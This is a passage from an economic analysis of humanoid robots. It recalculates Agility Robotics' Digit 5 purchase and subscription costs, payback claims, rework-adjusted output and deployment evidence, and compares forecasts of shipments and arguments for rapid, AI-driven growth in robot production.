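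It is unclear whether each robot handled 1,200 parcels an hour or all six robots at the site did so together. Huxiu attributes the figure to the site but compares it with one worker's speed, which makes the per-robot reading more likely. Each robot would then handle one parcel every three seconds. If the six handled 1,200 between them, each had a sixth of a skilled worker's output and the cost would be $90 per human-equivalent hour. Robotera could settle the question by publishing the count for one robot, along with its errors.

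GXO's figures leave much more room for doubt. GXO runs warehouses for other companies. At its site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Agility's Digit moves plastic totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor. Digit passed 100,000 totes in November 2025, about 17 months after it started there, with about 98% accuracy, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). That averages about 196 totes a day for the whole site.

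Calculating each robot's hourly rate requires the number of robots and the hours each worked, and neither is public. One robot working a single shift every weekday would have worked about 2,950 hours and averaged 34 totes an hour. Two robots working double shifts would have averaged fewer than nine each. One robot working only two hours each weekday would have averaged about 136, more than the 100 an hour assumed for a human worker in earlier examples. The total also depends on how many totes the site had to move.

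钛媒体 nevertheless suggests that Digit may cost two to seven times as much as people for the same work, assuming it works at between a fifth and a fifteenth of a person's speed. 钛媒体 acknowledges that this is a sensitivity analysis, not a measurement. Better evidence about the economics comes from the customer, GXO, whose chief executive said in August that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots without yet earning a return and expected to need several more years. In October GXO agreed to use Digit at two more sites, presumably in part to gain experience before the robots improve.

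Figure's results at BMW are also hard to interpret because a person at the robots' station would have had to wait for the line too. The target cycle was 84 seconds, with only 37 allowed for loading, so a robot that kept up would have a q of one even if it moved more slowly than a person. The robots ran for 1,250 hours to do about 700 hours' work at the target pace. That makes q 0.56 if a person would have kept to the target throughout, or one if the extra time was all spent waiting for the line.

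Morgan Stanley assumes that one humanoid will do the work of two people, according to OODA Loop. None of these deployments supports that assumption, unless the robot does the extra work by running for two shifts.

### Errors and rework

Speed alone overstates q, because someone has to find and correct the robot's mistakes. If r is the robot's speed relative to a worker's, p the share of items it handles correctly, and c the time a person needs to put one error right, measured in multiples of the time to handle one item normally, then:

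q = r × (1 − (1 − p) × c)

Strictly, p should count only the mistakes a person wouldn't have made, since workers misplace totes too. The table shows q for a robot that matches a worker's pace of 100 totes an hour, or 36 seconds each.

| Accuracy | 1 minute to correct an error | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

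At 98% accuracy, a robot as fast as a person could save a great deal of labour or none. A dropped tote takes a minute to put back. A tote that goes to the wrong customer may take half an hour to trace, and two of those an hour would occupy a whole worker. This is why Figure's target of more than 99% correct placements at BMW matters as much as its cycle time. (The time spent on corrections belongs in either q or S, but not both.)

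Figure has published one result that includes both speed and accuracy. In June 2025, it reported that its robot took 4.05 seconds to turn over a parcel for scanning, down from about 5 seconds a few months earlier. The share of parcels with the barcode facing the right way rose from about 70% to 95%. The robot's speed increased by about 23%, from 720 parcels an hour to 889, but the number of correctly placed parcels increased by about two thirds, from 504 an hour to 844. The number of parcels that someone or something else had to fix fell from 216 an hour to 44.

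### Competition from special-purpose machines

A humanoid can cost less than a worker and still be a bad purchase if a simpler machine costs even less. At Flowery Branch, wheeled robots bring the totes and Digit moves them the short distance to a conveyor. A company designing that warehouse from scratch could build a transfer device to do the same job.

FNArena (2025) reports that Amazon and Walmart rely on wheeled robots and other non-humanoid systems, and cites a broker's estimate that Amazon's newest warehouses could cut fulfillment costs by $0.60 to $1.20 per unit, from about $3. Amazon has also tested Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, and invested in the company. 钛媒体, citing press accounts of Agility's filings, reports that Amazon was no longer an active commercial customer by June 2026. Agility says it completed several pilots there and hopes to continue with Digit 5, so this may be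 a pause.

The industrial arm offers a rough way to calculate when a humanoid wins. An average arm costs $30,800 and the equipment and engineering around it another $61,600. Suppose the arm lasts 12 years and keeps pace with one worker, while the rest has to be replaced whenever the job changes. The humanoid costs $90,000, lasts five years and, generously, needs no new engineering for a new job. Leaving out upkeep and supervision, the yearly costs are:

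arm = $30,800 / 12 + $61,600 / years the job lasts

humanoid = $18,000 / q

If the humanoid works as fast as a person, it is cheaper for jobs that last less than about four years. If it works at half that pace, the site needs two humanoids, and the limit falls to about 22 months. Faster arms would lower both limits, and retraining costs for the humanoid would lower them further.

Conventional machines therefore tend to take the steady, high-volume jobs that would give a humanoid the most hours. 钛媒体 concludes that humanoids are worth more in buildings designed for people than in those already arranged around machines. Older factories and smaller warehouses are designed for people, but they often run fewer shifts. A forecast that assumes both 6,000 hours of work a year and no cheaper machine for the job needs a reason why the site didn't automate years ago. Some sites have one, such as a product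 that changes every season.

### How quickly output could rise

Most of the recent progress in robot learning comes from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on data from many robots and tasks, then adapted to a particular job with much less new data. Until recently, engineers adapted them mainly by behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy a teleoperator's movements. People work slowly when they teleoperate a robot, and the network copies their pace. In about 2024, General Robots doubted that autonomous robots would soon work faster than teleoperated ones. It had by then measured a robot taking 45 seconds to wipe a table that a person wiped in 4.5 seconds.

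Reinforcement learning is one way past this limit. The robot repeats the task, and training strengthens whatever led to quick and successful attempts, including movements no teleoperator demonstrated. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that this method had more than doubled the throughput of its π*0.6 model on some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and had cut failures by at least half. The tests used robot arms, not complete humanoids, but the same kind of model can control a humanoid's arms.

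Software improvements can also reach every robot in a fleet without new hardware. Minevich's $90,000 robot costs $24 per human-equivalent hour at half a worker's pace. Raising that pace to 80% of a worker's (q = 0.8), UBTECH's target for 2027, would lower the cost to $15. Halving the robot's price would have the same effect, but only for customers who bought a new one.

Having more robots in use should also help the software improve. Tam expects data from UBTECH's factory robots to improve later ones, and Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst makes a similar argument about Digit, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Agility also trains its software in tens of thousands of simulated situations at once. The advantage depends on how well lessons from one building apply in the next. Robotera's robots lost five sixths of their speed in the move from Beijing to Shenzhen. By the end of May 2026, the company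 had more than 100 robots in over ten logistics centres, Huxiu reports. It would be strong evidence of fast improvement if the later centres reached full speed in weeks instead of half a year.

Roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, made the best-known argument for slower progress in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People handle objects largely by touch, using about 17,000 receptors in each hand, while humanoid makers train their robots mostly on video and recorded movements. Brooks points out that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already had good ways of capturing sound and pictures, but they have nothing comparable for touch. More video would be of limited help, because it doesn't record the forces involved in handling objects.

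Evidence from the year since gives some support to both sides. Robotera's parcels include soft bags and awkward shapes, so robots can match a worker's speed with less dexterous hands, at least when a slightly clumsy grip does no harm. Progress on finer work has been slower. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Wang said in August 2026 that robots' movements can still go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says UBTECH must solve problems with dexterity, motion control and its hands to reach 80%.

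Wang has also become less optimistic about timing. In 2025 he expected a breakthrough in robotics like ChatGPT's within five years. A year later he said it would take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. He defines the breakthrough as a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and handle about 80% of tasks on spoken or written instructions. Such a robot would still need a person for about one task in five. In the table above, even 98% accuracy can be too low.

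Forecasts for simple, repetitive handling therefore have better support than those for physical labour in general. For totes and parcels, a q of 0.8 to 1 by 2030 seems likely at sites where the maker has had time to adjust the robots. For assembly, packing mixed goods or household chores, no published deployment shows a humanoid working near a person's pace for a whole shift.

Better software should lower S and raise q together, because a robot that fails less often also needs help less often. If the $12-an-hour robot works at half a worker's pace, makes one three-minute call for help an hour, and shares a helper with nine other robots, it costs about $34 per human-equivalent hour, barely less than the worker's $36. If it works at 80% of a worker's pace, calls once per shift, and shares a helper with 49 others, it costs about $16.

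## Agility's published cost model, recalculated

Agility Robotics has gone further than other humanoid makers by publishing a price, a service life and a work schedule for the same robot. The figures come from a Form S-4, filed with the US securities regulator before Agility's merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed shell company set up to buy a private one. The merger closed on 4 November 2026 and raised about $465 million before expenses (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). The prices are for Digit 5, the model Agility unveiled in September. Agility describes them as illustrative, and each customer negotiates its own contract.

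### Two offers for the same robot

A customer can buy Digit 5 for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, this comes to about $400,000. A customer can instead subscribe for $8,500 a month, which includes software and maintenance, plus a one-time fee of about $25,000, or about $535,000 over five years.

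| Schedule | Hours a year | Purchase, per hour | Subscription, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 2,000 | $40.00 | $53.50 |
| Two shifts | 4,000 | $20.00 | $26.75 |
| Agility's assumption, 120 hours a week | 6,240 | $12.82 | $17.15 |

Agility's schedule of two ten-hour shifts, six days a week, comes to 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours over five years. Digit 5 recharges for nine minutes after every 90 minutes of work, which would take up about 11 of the 120 weekly hours and raise the purchase cost to $14.10 an hour.

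Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour. A purchased Digit matches that cost if it works about 2,620 hours a year, or 50 a week. With a subscription, it has to work about 68 hours a week. Rojas (2026) calculates the same figure in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*. On a single shift, neither option is cheaper than the worker, even if the robot works just as fast.

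The break-even point also depends on which worker the robot is compared with. In *Agility Robotics: The $8,500 Question* (2026), Santosh Sankar of the venture firm Dynamo uses a lower benchmark of $24 to $28 an hour, based on the national median wage for people who move materials by hand. He says that at that rate, a subscription breaks even at 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly two full shifts. Agility's $30.50 is closer to the roughly $32 an hour that this work costs in warehouses.

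Over five years, a subscriber pays $135,000 more than a buyer. After three years, however, they have spent about the same, $331,000 for the subscriber and $328,000 for the buyer. A customer who expects Digit 5 to wear out or become obsolete within three years would therefore spend less by subscribing, provided the contract allows early cancellation. Part of the extra $135,000 pays Agility for taking on that risk.

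### The 1.1-year payback

Agility told investors that a customer would recover its initial spending in about 1.1 years. Huxiu shows how the company reached that figure. A robot that replaces $30.50 of labour in each of 6,240 hours saves about $190,000 a year, and Agility compares this with the $200,000 purchase price. The calculation leaves out deployment, software and maintenance. With those costs included:

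payback = $220,000 / ($190,320 − $36,000) ≈ 1.4 years

That would still be a very good return on a machine. The omitted costs matter far more on a shorter schedule, because the $36,000 a year stays the same while the savings shrink.

| Schedule | Payback if Digit matches a worker | Payback at half a worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 8.8 years | Never |
| Two shifts | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
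| 120 hours a week | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |

On one shift, the robot replaces $61,000 of labour a year, which leaves $25,000 after upkeep to pay off the initial $220,000. The robot would reach the end of its assumed life long before it had paid off that sum. At half a worker's output, it would replace only $30,500 of labour a year, which is less than its upkeep, so a single-shift site would lose money even if it got the robot for free.

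Half a worker's output is in line with the JPMorgan and UBTECH figures for current humanoids. Agility has published none for Digit.

Agility also projects a saving of about $670,000 per robot over five years. It assumes that labour costs rise 5% a year, so a worker who costs $30.50 an hour now would cost about $37 an hour in the fifth year. At those rates, 31,200 hours of labour are worth about $1.05 million. Subtracting the robot's $400,000 cost leaves $650,000, close to Agility's figure.

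If the robot produces half as much as a worker, the saving drops to about $126,000. If the site also pays one helper to look after every ten robots, the saving falls to about $21,000. Without the assumed wage growth, the customer loses about $19,000. All of these figures use Agility's assumptions of a 120-hour week and a five-year robot life.

Agility's earlier forecast, from July 2024, was for payback in under two years (Crowe, 2024, *Here's what it could cost to hire a Digit humanoid*). Two years later, GXO, Digit's first paying customer, was still waiting for a return.

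### What Agility has sold so far

Agility's accounts partly support the purchase price. In 2025 Agility had sales of $1.78 million, including $1.55 million from robots sold outright. Sankar found one order for five robots at $210,000 each, close to the $200,000 price now on offer. But the buyer was an investor in Agility, and nearly two thirds of the year's sales were to related parties (customers with a stake in the company or another close connection to it). An investor may accept a price that an ordinary warehouse operator would refuse.

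There is much less evidence that customers will pay the subscription price of $8,500 a month. Agility's 2025 revenue from deployments and services, including training and development projects, was $213,349, enough to pay for one robot for 25 months at that price. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had total revenue of $174,362, enough to pay for three or four robots over the six months. Agility counted nine committed customer sites in October, so it has probably been earning far less than the advertised rate on most of its robots at customers' sites.

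The accounts also suggest a smaller fleet than the roughly 150 robots Gasgoo said Agility shipped in 2025. The $1.55 million in sales would be about seven robots at $210,000 each. Sankar calculates that Agility moved roughly another $10 million worth of robots from inventory to its own deployed fleet. If each was worth at least the $125,000 its parts cost, that is at most 80 robots.

As far as outsiders can tell, Digits have not worked close to 120 hours a week. 钛媒体 divides the fleet's 65,000 hours by nine sites, assuming each site had three to five robots for one to two years. This gives 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, compared with 6,240 in Agility's model. At those hours, the purchase option would cost $33 to $111 an hour. The estimate depends on guesses about the number of robots, and low hours are normal in a pilot, where engineers are still adjusting the machine.

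A subscription costs the same however much the robot works, so the cost per tote at GXO's site in Georgia can be estimated without knowing the robots' hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's October slides list three robots at GXO. Three subscriptions at $8,500 a month for the 17 months it took to move 100,000 totes would have cost $433,500, or $4.34 a tote. A worker who costs $30.50 an hour and moves 100 totes an hour costs 31 cents a tote.

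GXO's real cost was probably lower than $4.34, since it signed up for an earlier Digit at an undisclosed price and may not have had three robots from the start. Even so, the gap suggests how expensive an underused subscription can be.

### The write-down and the large order

Agility's assumption that its robots last five years is also in doubt. In 2025 the company wrote down the value of its equipment, mainly deployed robots, by $2.8 million, or about 15%, leaving $15.9 million. Agility didn't disclose which items had lost value, but Sankar suspects they were older Digits that it was retiring before they reached five years. If so, those robots had shorter lives than Agility assumed in both offers.

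A buyer also depends on Agility surviving for five years, because nobody else can service the robot. Before the merger, management warned that the company's cash would not last 12 months. The $465 million removes the immediate danger, but Agility used about $100 million in 2025, and the parts for 1,000 Digit 5s would cost another $150 million.

The strongest evidence of demand is an order worth more than $300 million. One customer, which is also a related party, has agreed to take 1,000 Digit 5s on three-year subscriptions, or about $100,000 per robot per year, almost exactly the advertised price. But the order is conditional. 钛媒体 reports that the customer will take each batch of robots only after Digit has been shown to work on that batch's type of task, and that the two companies must agree on a throughput target each time.

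These conditions sensibly protect the customer from paying for slow robots. They also mean the order isn't yet proof that Digit is worth $8,500 a month, because the customer will decide that later, task by task.

For each robot deployed, Agility will also give the customer 453 warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares at a set price. 钛媒体 suggests this lowers the quality of the revenue. The effect is probably small. Agility's shares closed at $11.51 on their first day of trading. If each warrant buys one share, the 453 shares were worth about $5,200, less than 2% of the $300,000 each robot should bring in over three years.

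Agility planned to release Digit 5 at the end of 2026, but told investors in October that the first customers would receive it in the first half of 2027 and that general sales would start at the end of that year or in early 2028. It has built about ten Digit 5s so far. GXO's two new sites will start with Digit 4, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Agility's illustrative plan to have 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

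### Parts at $150,000, $75,000 and $30,000

Reports of Digit's parts cost differ because they refer to different models. *A Deep Dive Into Agility Robotics*, by the investor and blogger gabbyssandbox, gives $125,000, while Sankar gives $150,000. Agility's finance chief, Michael Beer, said at the October investor day that Digit 4's parts cost about $125,000 and that Digit 5's will cost about $150,000 at launch, because the new robot is larger and has more sensors and a safety computer. The ability to work without fences therefore makes the robot about 20% more expensive to build, at least for now.

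Agility expects to spend another $15,000 to install each robot and $15,000 a year to service it. This brings its direct cost per robot over five years to $240,000, which leaves $160,000 from a sale or $295,000 from a subscription for assembly, development, overheads and profit.

Most of the $160,000 comes from the service contract. Agility charges $36,000 a year for work it expects to cost $15,000, which earns it $105,000 over five years. The robot sells for only $50,000 more than its parts cost. Parts make up 75% of its price, compared with 37% to 55% in Roland Berger's projection for 2035, so the $200,000 price already relies on cheaper parts or profitable servicing.

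Agility's target is to reduce the parts cost to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the second step implies:

fall per doubling of yearly volume = 1 − (30,000 / 75,000)^(1/3.32) ≈ 24%

An experience curve uses cumulative production, not yearly volume, but the two double at about the same pace when output grows by a steady percentage. Agility therefore assumes a slightly faster decline per doubling than the 20% for lithium-ion cells, and more than twice the 10% that Bank of America's forecast implies for Chinese humanoids. The decline for solar modules was about 23%, so Agility's target is ambitious but not unprecedented.

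Beer named three ways to achieve the planned $120,000 saving: a redesigned actuator, partnerships with suppliers of standard parts, and volume discounts. Actuators account for about 25% of the parts cost, and discounts should save about 20%. Even if the new actuators cost nothing, the remaining parts would cost $112,500, or $90,000 after a 20% discount. At least half of the saving must therefore come from the supplier partnerships or from design changes that Agility hasn't described.

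A cost of $30,000 is technically possible for some kind of humanoid, since Bank of America already puts the parts for a Chinese robot at $35,000. But 钛媒体 reports that American suppliers provide about 75% of Digit's nearly 6,000 parts. This protects Agility from trade restrictions but keeps it from buying motors and gears from the cheapest sources.

Volume is another obstacle, because Agility plans to build fewer than 10,000 robots a year for most of the next decade. The company's illustrative schedule has about 7,000 Digit 5s in operation in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If each robot lasts five years, all 25,000 must be built between 2031 and 2035, an average of 5,000 a year. At that volume, parts cost about $40,000 per robot on Agility's cost curve.

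### Who would benefit from cheaper parts

Lower production costs might not lower the customer's bill. Beer projected that Agility's gross margin on a subscription would rise from about 50% at first to 70% at 1,000 robots a year and 75% at 10,000. Agility would earn those margins if its costs fell as planned and the customer kept paying about the same. If parts cost $30,000, for instance, Agility's direct cost would be $120,000 over five years, or 22% of the $535,000 a subscriber pays.

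Competition could force Agility to share the savings, as it did with Unitree in China. The lowest price Agility could then charge for Digit, with no profit or overheads, would be $120,000 over five years, or $12 an hour on one shift, $6 on two and $3.85 at 120 hours a week. Parts make up only a quarter of that $120,000, and the rest is installation and servicing. Interest would add about $8,000 over the five years if Agility borrowed the $30,000 for parts at 10%, the upper end of what Beer hopes to pay.

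### A hypothetical $25,000 robot

The next example tests how much a cheap robot would help a customer. It uses a hypothetical humanoid that costs $25,000, about what Unitree's customers paid on average in 2025, but is strong and safe enough for warehouse work. The robot lasts three years and needs $5,000 of upkeep a year. The site has 4,000 hours of work for it, its availability is 85%, and it does 60% as much work per operating hour as a human worker. One helper at $30.50 an hour looks after ten robots, and electricity costs 7.5 cents per operating hour.

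cost per human-equivalent hour = ($8,333 + $5,000 + $12,200 + $255) / (4,000 × 0.85 × 0.60) = $25,788 / 2,040 ≈ $12.64

This robot would be a good purchase, since it would cost less than half as much as the worker in Agility's model, who costs $30.50 an hour. Digit 5, bought at its advertised price and used under the same conditions for five years, would cost about $45 an hour.

The helper accounts for $5.98 of the $12.64, the robot for $4.08, upkeep for $2.45 and electricity for $0.13. If the robot were free, an hour's worth of human work would still cost $8.56.

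The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The better and worse values are roughly the limits of what seems plausible for a robot in this price range over the next ten years.

| Input | Starting value | Worse value | Cost | Better value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative output | 60% | 30% | $25.28 | 100% | $7.58 |
| Robots per helper | 10 | 5 | $18.62 | 50 | $7.86 |
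| Scheduled hours a year | 4,000 | 2,000 | $19.18 | 6,000 | $10.46 |
| Purchase price | $25,000 | $50,000 | $16.73 | $12,500 | $10.60 |
| Availability | 85% | 70% | $15.32 | 95% | $11.32 |
| Upkeep a year | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15.09 | $2,500 | $11.42 |
| Service life | 3 years | 2 years | $14.68 | 5 years | $11.01 |

The robot's output relative to a worker's and the supervision it needs affect the cost most. Raising its output to a worker's level would save more than getting the robot for free, and so would having one helper cover 50 robots. Halving the purchase price saves only about $2 because the robot is already cheap. The ranking would be different for a $200,000 Digit, whose purchase price is still a large part of the total.

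Better software could change several inputs at once. If the $25,000 robot reached 80% of a worker's output and one helper could look after 20 robots, it would cost $7.24 per human-equivalent hour with no change to the hardware. Both that output and that number of robots per helper are plausible for totes and parcels by 2030.

With every input at its better value, the cost falls to about $1.60, so a figure below $2 is arithmetically possible even with supervision and upkeep included. That requires a $12,500 robot that works at a person's pace for 5,700 hours a year over five years, with $2,500 of annual upkeep and 2% of a helper's time. With every input at its worse value, the cost is about $113.

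Further cuts in the robot's price would do little to bring the hourly cost down from $1.60 to the ten cents that RethinkX predicts for 2045. The helper alone accounts for 64 cents of that $1.60. Even if the robot, its upkeep and its electricity were free, one helper at $30.50 an hour would have to look after more than 320 robots for the cost to fall to ten cents.

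## What hourly costs imply for the pace of physical automation

A company won't replace a worker with a robot that is only slightly cheaper. It also has to rearrange the work, retrain staff and accept the risk that the robot disappoints. It will switch if:

robot's cost per human-equivalent hour < w × (1 − m) − T / (h × y)

Here w is the fully loaded cost of an hour of labour, and m is the margin the company wants for risk. T is the one-off cost per robot of reorganising the work, excluding installation. The robot does h human-equivalent hours of work a year, and the company wants to recover T within y years.

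Suppose a company wants robot work to cost 20% less than human labour, and wants to recover the $20,000 per robot it spends on switching within two years. The hypothetical $25,000 robot from the previous section does 2,040 human-equivalent hours of work a year on two shifts. In an American warehouse, where labour costs $36 an hour, the 20% margin leaves $28.80. Recovering the switching cost takes another $4.90 an hour, so the robot's work would have to cost less than $23.90 an hour. On one shift the robot does half as much work, which doubles the switching cost per hour and lowers the limit to $19.00. The robot costs $12.64 an hour on two shifts and $19.18 on one, so the warehouse would buy it for two shifts but narrowly reject it for one.

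### Which work becomes worth automating first

The table applies the same assumptions to other workplaces. The foreign labour costs are round approximations. Three shifts means 6,000 hours a year.

| Workplace | Labour cost per hour | Highest acceptable robot cost, one shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German factory | $45 | $26.20 | $31.10 | $32.70 |
| American warehouse | $36 | $19.00 | $23.90 | $25.50 |
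| American shop | $25 | $10.20 | $15.10 | $16.70 |
| Romanian factory | $15 | $2.20 | $7.10 | $8.70 |
| Chinese factory | $8 | None | $1.50 | $3.10 |
| Indian factory | $3 | None | None | None |

At $30 per human-equivalent hour, only the German factory would buy robots, and only if they worked two or more shifts. At $15, the American warehouse would buy them on any schedule, and the shop would just barely buy them for two shifts. The Romanian factory would buy at $5 and the Chinese one at $1, both only for at least two shifts. The Indian factory would reject robots even at $1, but reorganising work costs less where the people doing it earn less. If reorganisation cost $5,000 per robot, an Indian factory on two shifts would pay up to about $1.20 an hour.

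Some employers will pay more than these limits because they can't find workers. Roland Berger reports that German companies need four months on average to fill a vacancy. An employer with an unfilled night-shift position compares the robot's cost with the value of the lost production, which may be far more than a wage.

Low wages also reduce the cost of supervising a robot, but they don't make its hardware cheaper. If the helper in the $25,000 example earned $8 an hour instead of $30.50, the robot would cost $8.23 per human-equivalent hour, still slightly more than the Chinese worker costs. China is the largest market for humanoids, but at the robots' current performance, it is one of the harder places to justify them by labour savings.

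A robot's hourly cost also depends on the job. On a more intricate task, where it produces a tenth of a person's output, the $25,000 robot would cost about $76 to do what a person does in an hour. Roland Berger expects humanoids to start with moving boxes and loading machines, then progress to collecting mixed parts for assembly, then to handling cables and fabrics, and finally to assembling whole machines. The cost of moving boxes may therefore fall to $5 an hour while the cost of assembly work remains far above the wage.

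### Who is buying humanoids now

The research firm Omdia estimates that roughly 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026), while its competitor IDC estimates about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

The estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. TechNode gives 19,100 robots, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counts for individual companies also differ. TechNode counts about 5,900 Unitree robots, while Counterpoint counts more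 than 7,000.

Few of these robots replaced workers. Counterpoint attributes 13% of shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Entertainment, research and the production of training data took more than 60%. IDC's breakdown is similar: education and research, performances and government data centres made up 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025. (TechNode's figure of over 70% is for a much broader category, "industrial and commercial" uses.)

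Current sales are therefore a poor test of hourly cost forecasts. A theatre company that rents a dancing robot doesn't care what the robot costs per human-equivalent hour. Public spending also drives some sales. In the first half of 2026, State Grid, China's state-owned electricity network, placed a ¥6.8 billion (about $1 billion) order for 500 humanoids, 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 four-legged ones, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. State Grid has a large budget and a wide range of physical tasks, but it ordered far more robots of other shapes than humanoids.

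### How many robots the forecasters expect

Unlike forecasts of robot costs, several forecasts of robot numbers have been much too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, but the industry passed 10,000 in 2025 and will probably pass 38,000 in 2026. Morgan Stanley started 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 for China that year, then raised it to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted just over 510,000 worldwide in 2030, and by September IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000.

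| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Over 50,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 | No figure |
| IDC | No figure | Over 750,000 | No figure |
| Roland Berger, baseline | No figure | 1 million | 10 million in 2035 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | No figure | 3 million | 30 million in 2035 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 3 billion in use by 2060 |
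| IDTechEx | No figure | No figure | Almost 1.8 million in 2036 |

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robots for 2026 looks too high even by IDC's count of first-half shipments. Forecasts for the 2030s differ far more. IDTechEx's forecast of 1.8 million robots, which covers car-making, logistics and homes, is less than a fifth of Roland Berger's baseline for a year earlier.

Humanoid shipments in 2026 will be roughly a twelfth of the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, which was about 600,000. If IDC or Bank of America is right about 2030, humanoids will outsell industrial arms within four years, though the arms took half a century to reach their current volume. The United States has installed only about 37,000 industrial robots a year over the last five years, according to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026). At full capacity,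 Agility's Oregon factory would need customers for 10,000 Digits a year, more than a quarter of that number.

### From robots to workers

The number of workers whose labour a fleet could supply is:

full-time workers = robots in service × (H × a × q) / 2,000

The $25,000 robot, running two shifts, does almost exactly one full-time worker's hours. On one shift, with 80% availability and half a person's hourly output, a robot does the work of 0.4 people.

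Bank of America's forecast implies that about 2.4 million humanoids will ship from 2026 to 2030. The estimates here assume that all of them still work at the end of 2030 and that each does one person's work. The bank cites a projection that warehousing, car-making and other manufacturing will take 72% of installations by 2027 (Lichtenberg). At that share, humanoids in those industries would do the work of 1.7 million people, or about 0.05% of the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers. If all those robots were in the United States, they would supply about 1% of its labour. Counterpoint puts the current share for manufacturing and logistics at 18%. At that share, humanoids would do the work of only about 430,000 people.

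Roland Berger's baseline implies about 25 million robots in service by 2035, assuming each lasts five years. If each robot did the physical work of one person, the fleet would match 0.7% of the world's labour force. If each worked 5,700 productive hours a year at a person's full pace, the fleet would match about 2%. Individual occupations could still change a great deal. American warehousing uses the labour of about 1.8 million full-time workers, so 25 million robots could in principle do all of that work many times over.

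### Arguments for very fast growth

Several writers expect far more robots, because they assume AI that can do nearly everything a human worker can. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with a $100,000 robot and production of 10,000 a year. At a 20% learning rate, a thousandfold increase in production lowers the price to about $10,000. If the robot works around the clock for three years, its hardware costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles this to allow for maintenance and adds three cents for electricity, for a total below $1 an hour.

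Todd bases his estimate of robot production volume on the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If the same factories made 80-kilogram robots at half the total weight of their current output, they could produce nearly a billion a year. Todd thinks they might convert in under five years. To reach that volume in five years from about 50,000 robots in 2026, production would have to double roughly every four months.

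Humanoid production has recently grown almost that fast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. But they consider the trend anomalous, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

The weight comparison is also weak, because a kilogram of car contains very few of the precision gears a robot needs. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of these gears could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. A billion would require 2,000 times that output. Todd himself warns that a single component could become the bottleneck, and that the expansion would probably take much longer without converted car factories.

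Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a country today can't usefully build factories faster than it can find people to staff them. If robots and AI did all the work, the economy could reinvest most of its output in more machines. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that physical output could then double about every year with 2017 production methods.

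Binder's example robot costs $30,000, works every hour of the year and replaces a $30-an-hour worker, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Over five years of such work, its hardware would cost 68 cents an hour. A $300,000 robot would cost almost $7 an hour over the same life. But the projected pace of growth depends surprisingly little on the robot's price. When his technical paper, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), assumes that robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years, because robots are a small part of all the equipment it needs.

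Binder's argument therefore depends on machines that can do every job in the chain from mine to factory without human help, not on an hourly cost close to RethinkX's ten cents. In the hourly cost formula, q must be near one for all industrial work and S near zero. Binder says his estimate agrees with others that assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025.

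RethinkX relies on a similar loop, in which robots lower the cost of making more robots. It projects that the hourly cost will fall from $1 in 2035 to ten cents in 2045. Cumulative production would have to double about once a year to achieve this, if each doubling cut costs by as much as it has for lithium-ion cells. Fewer doublings could be enough if robots replaced most of the paid labour in their own supply chain.

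| Argument | Hourly cost | Doubling time needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Under $1 | About 4 months, for robot production over five years | Car factories can switch to robots |
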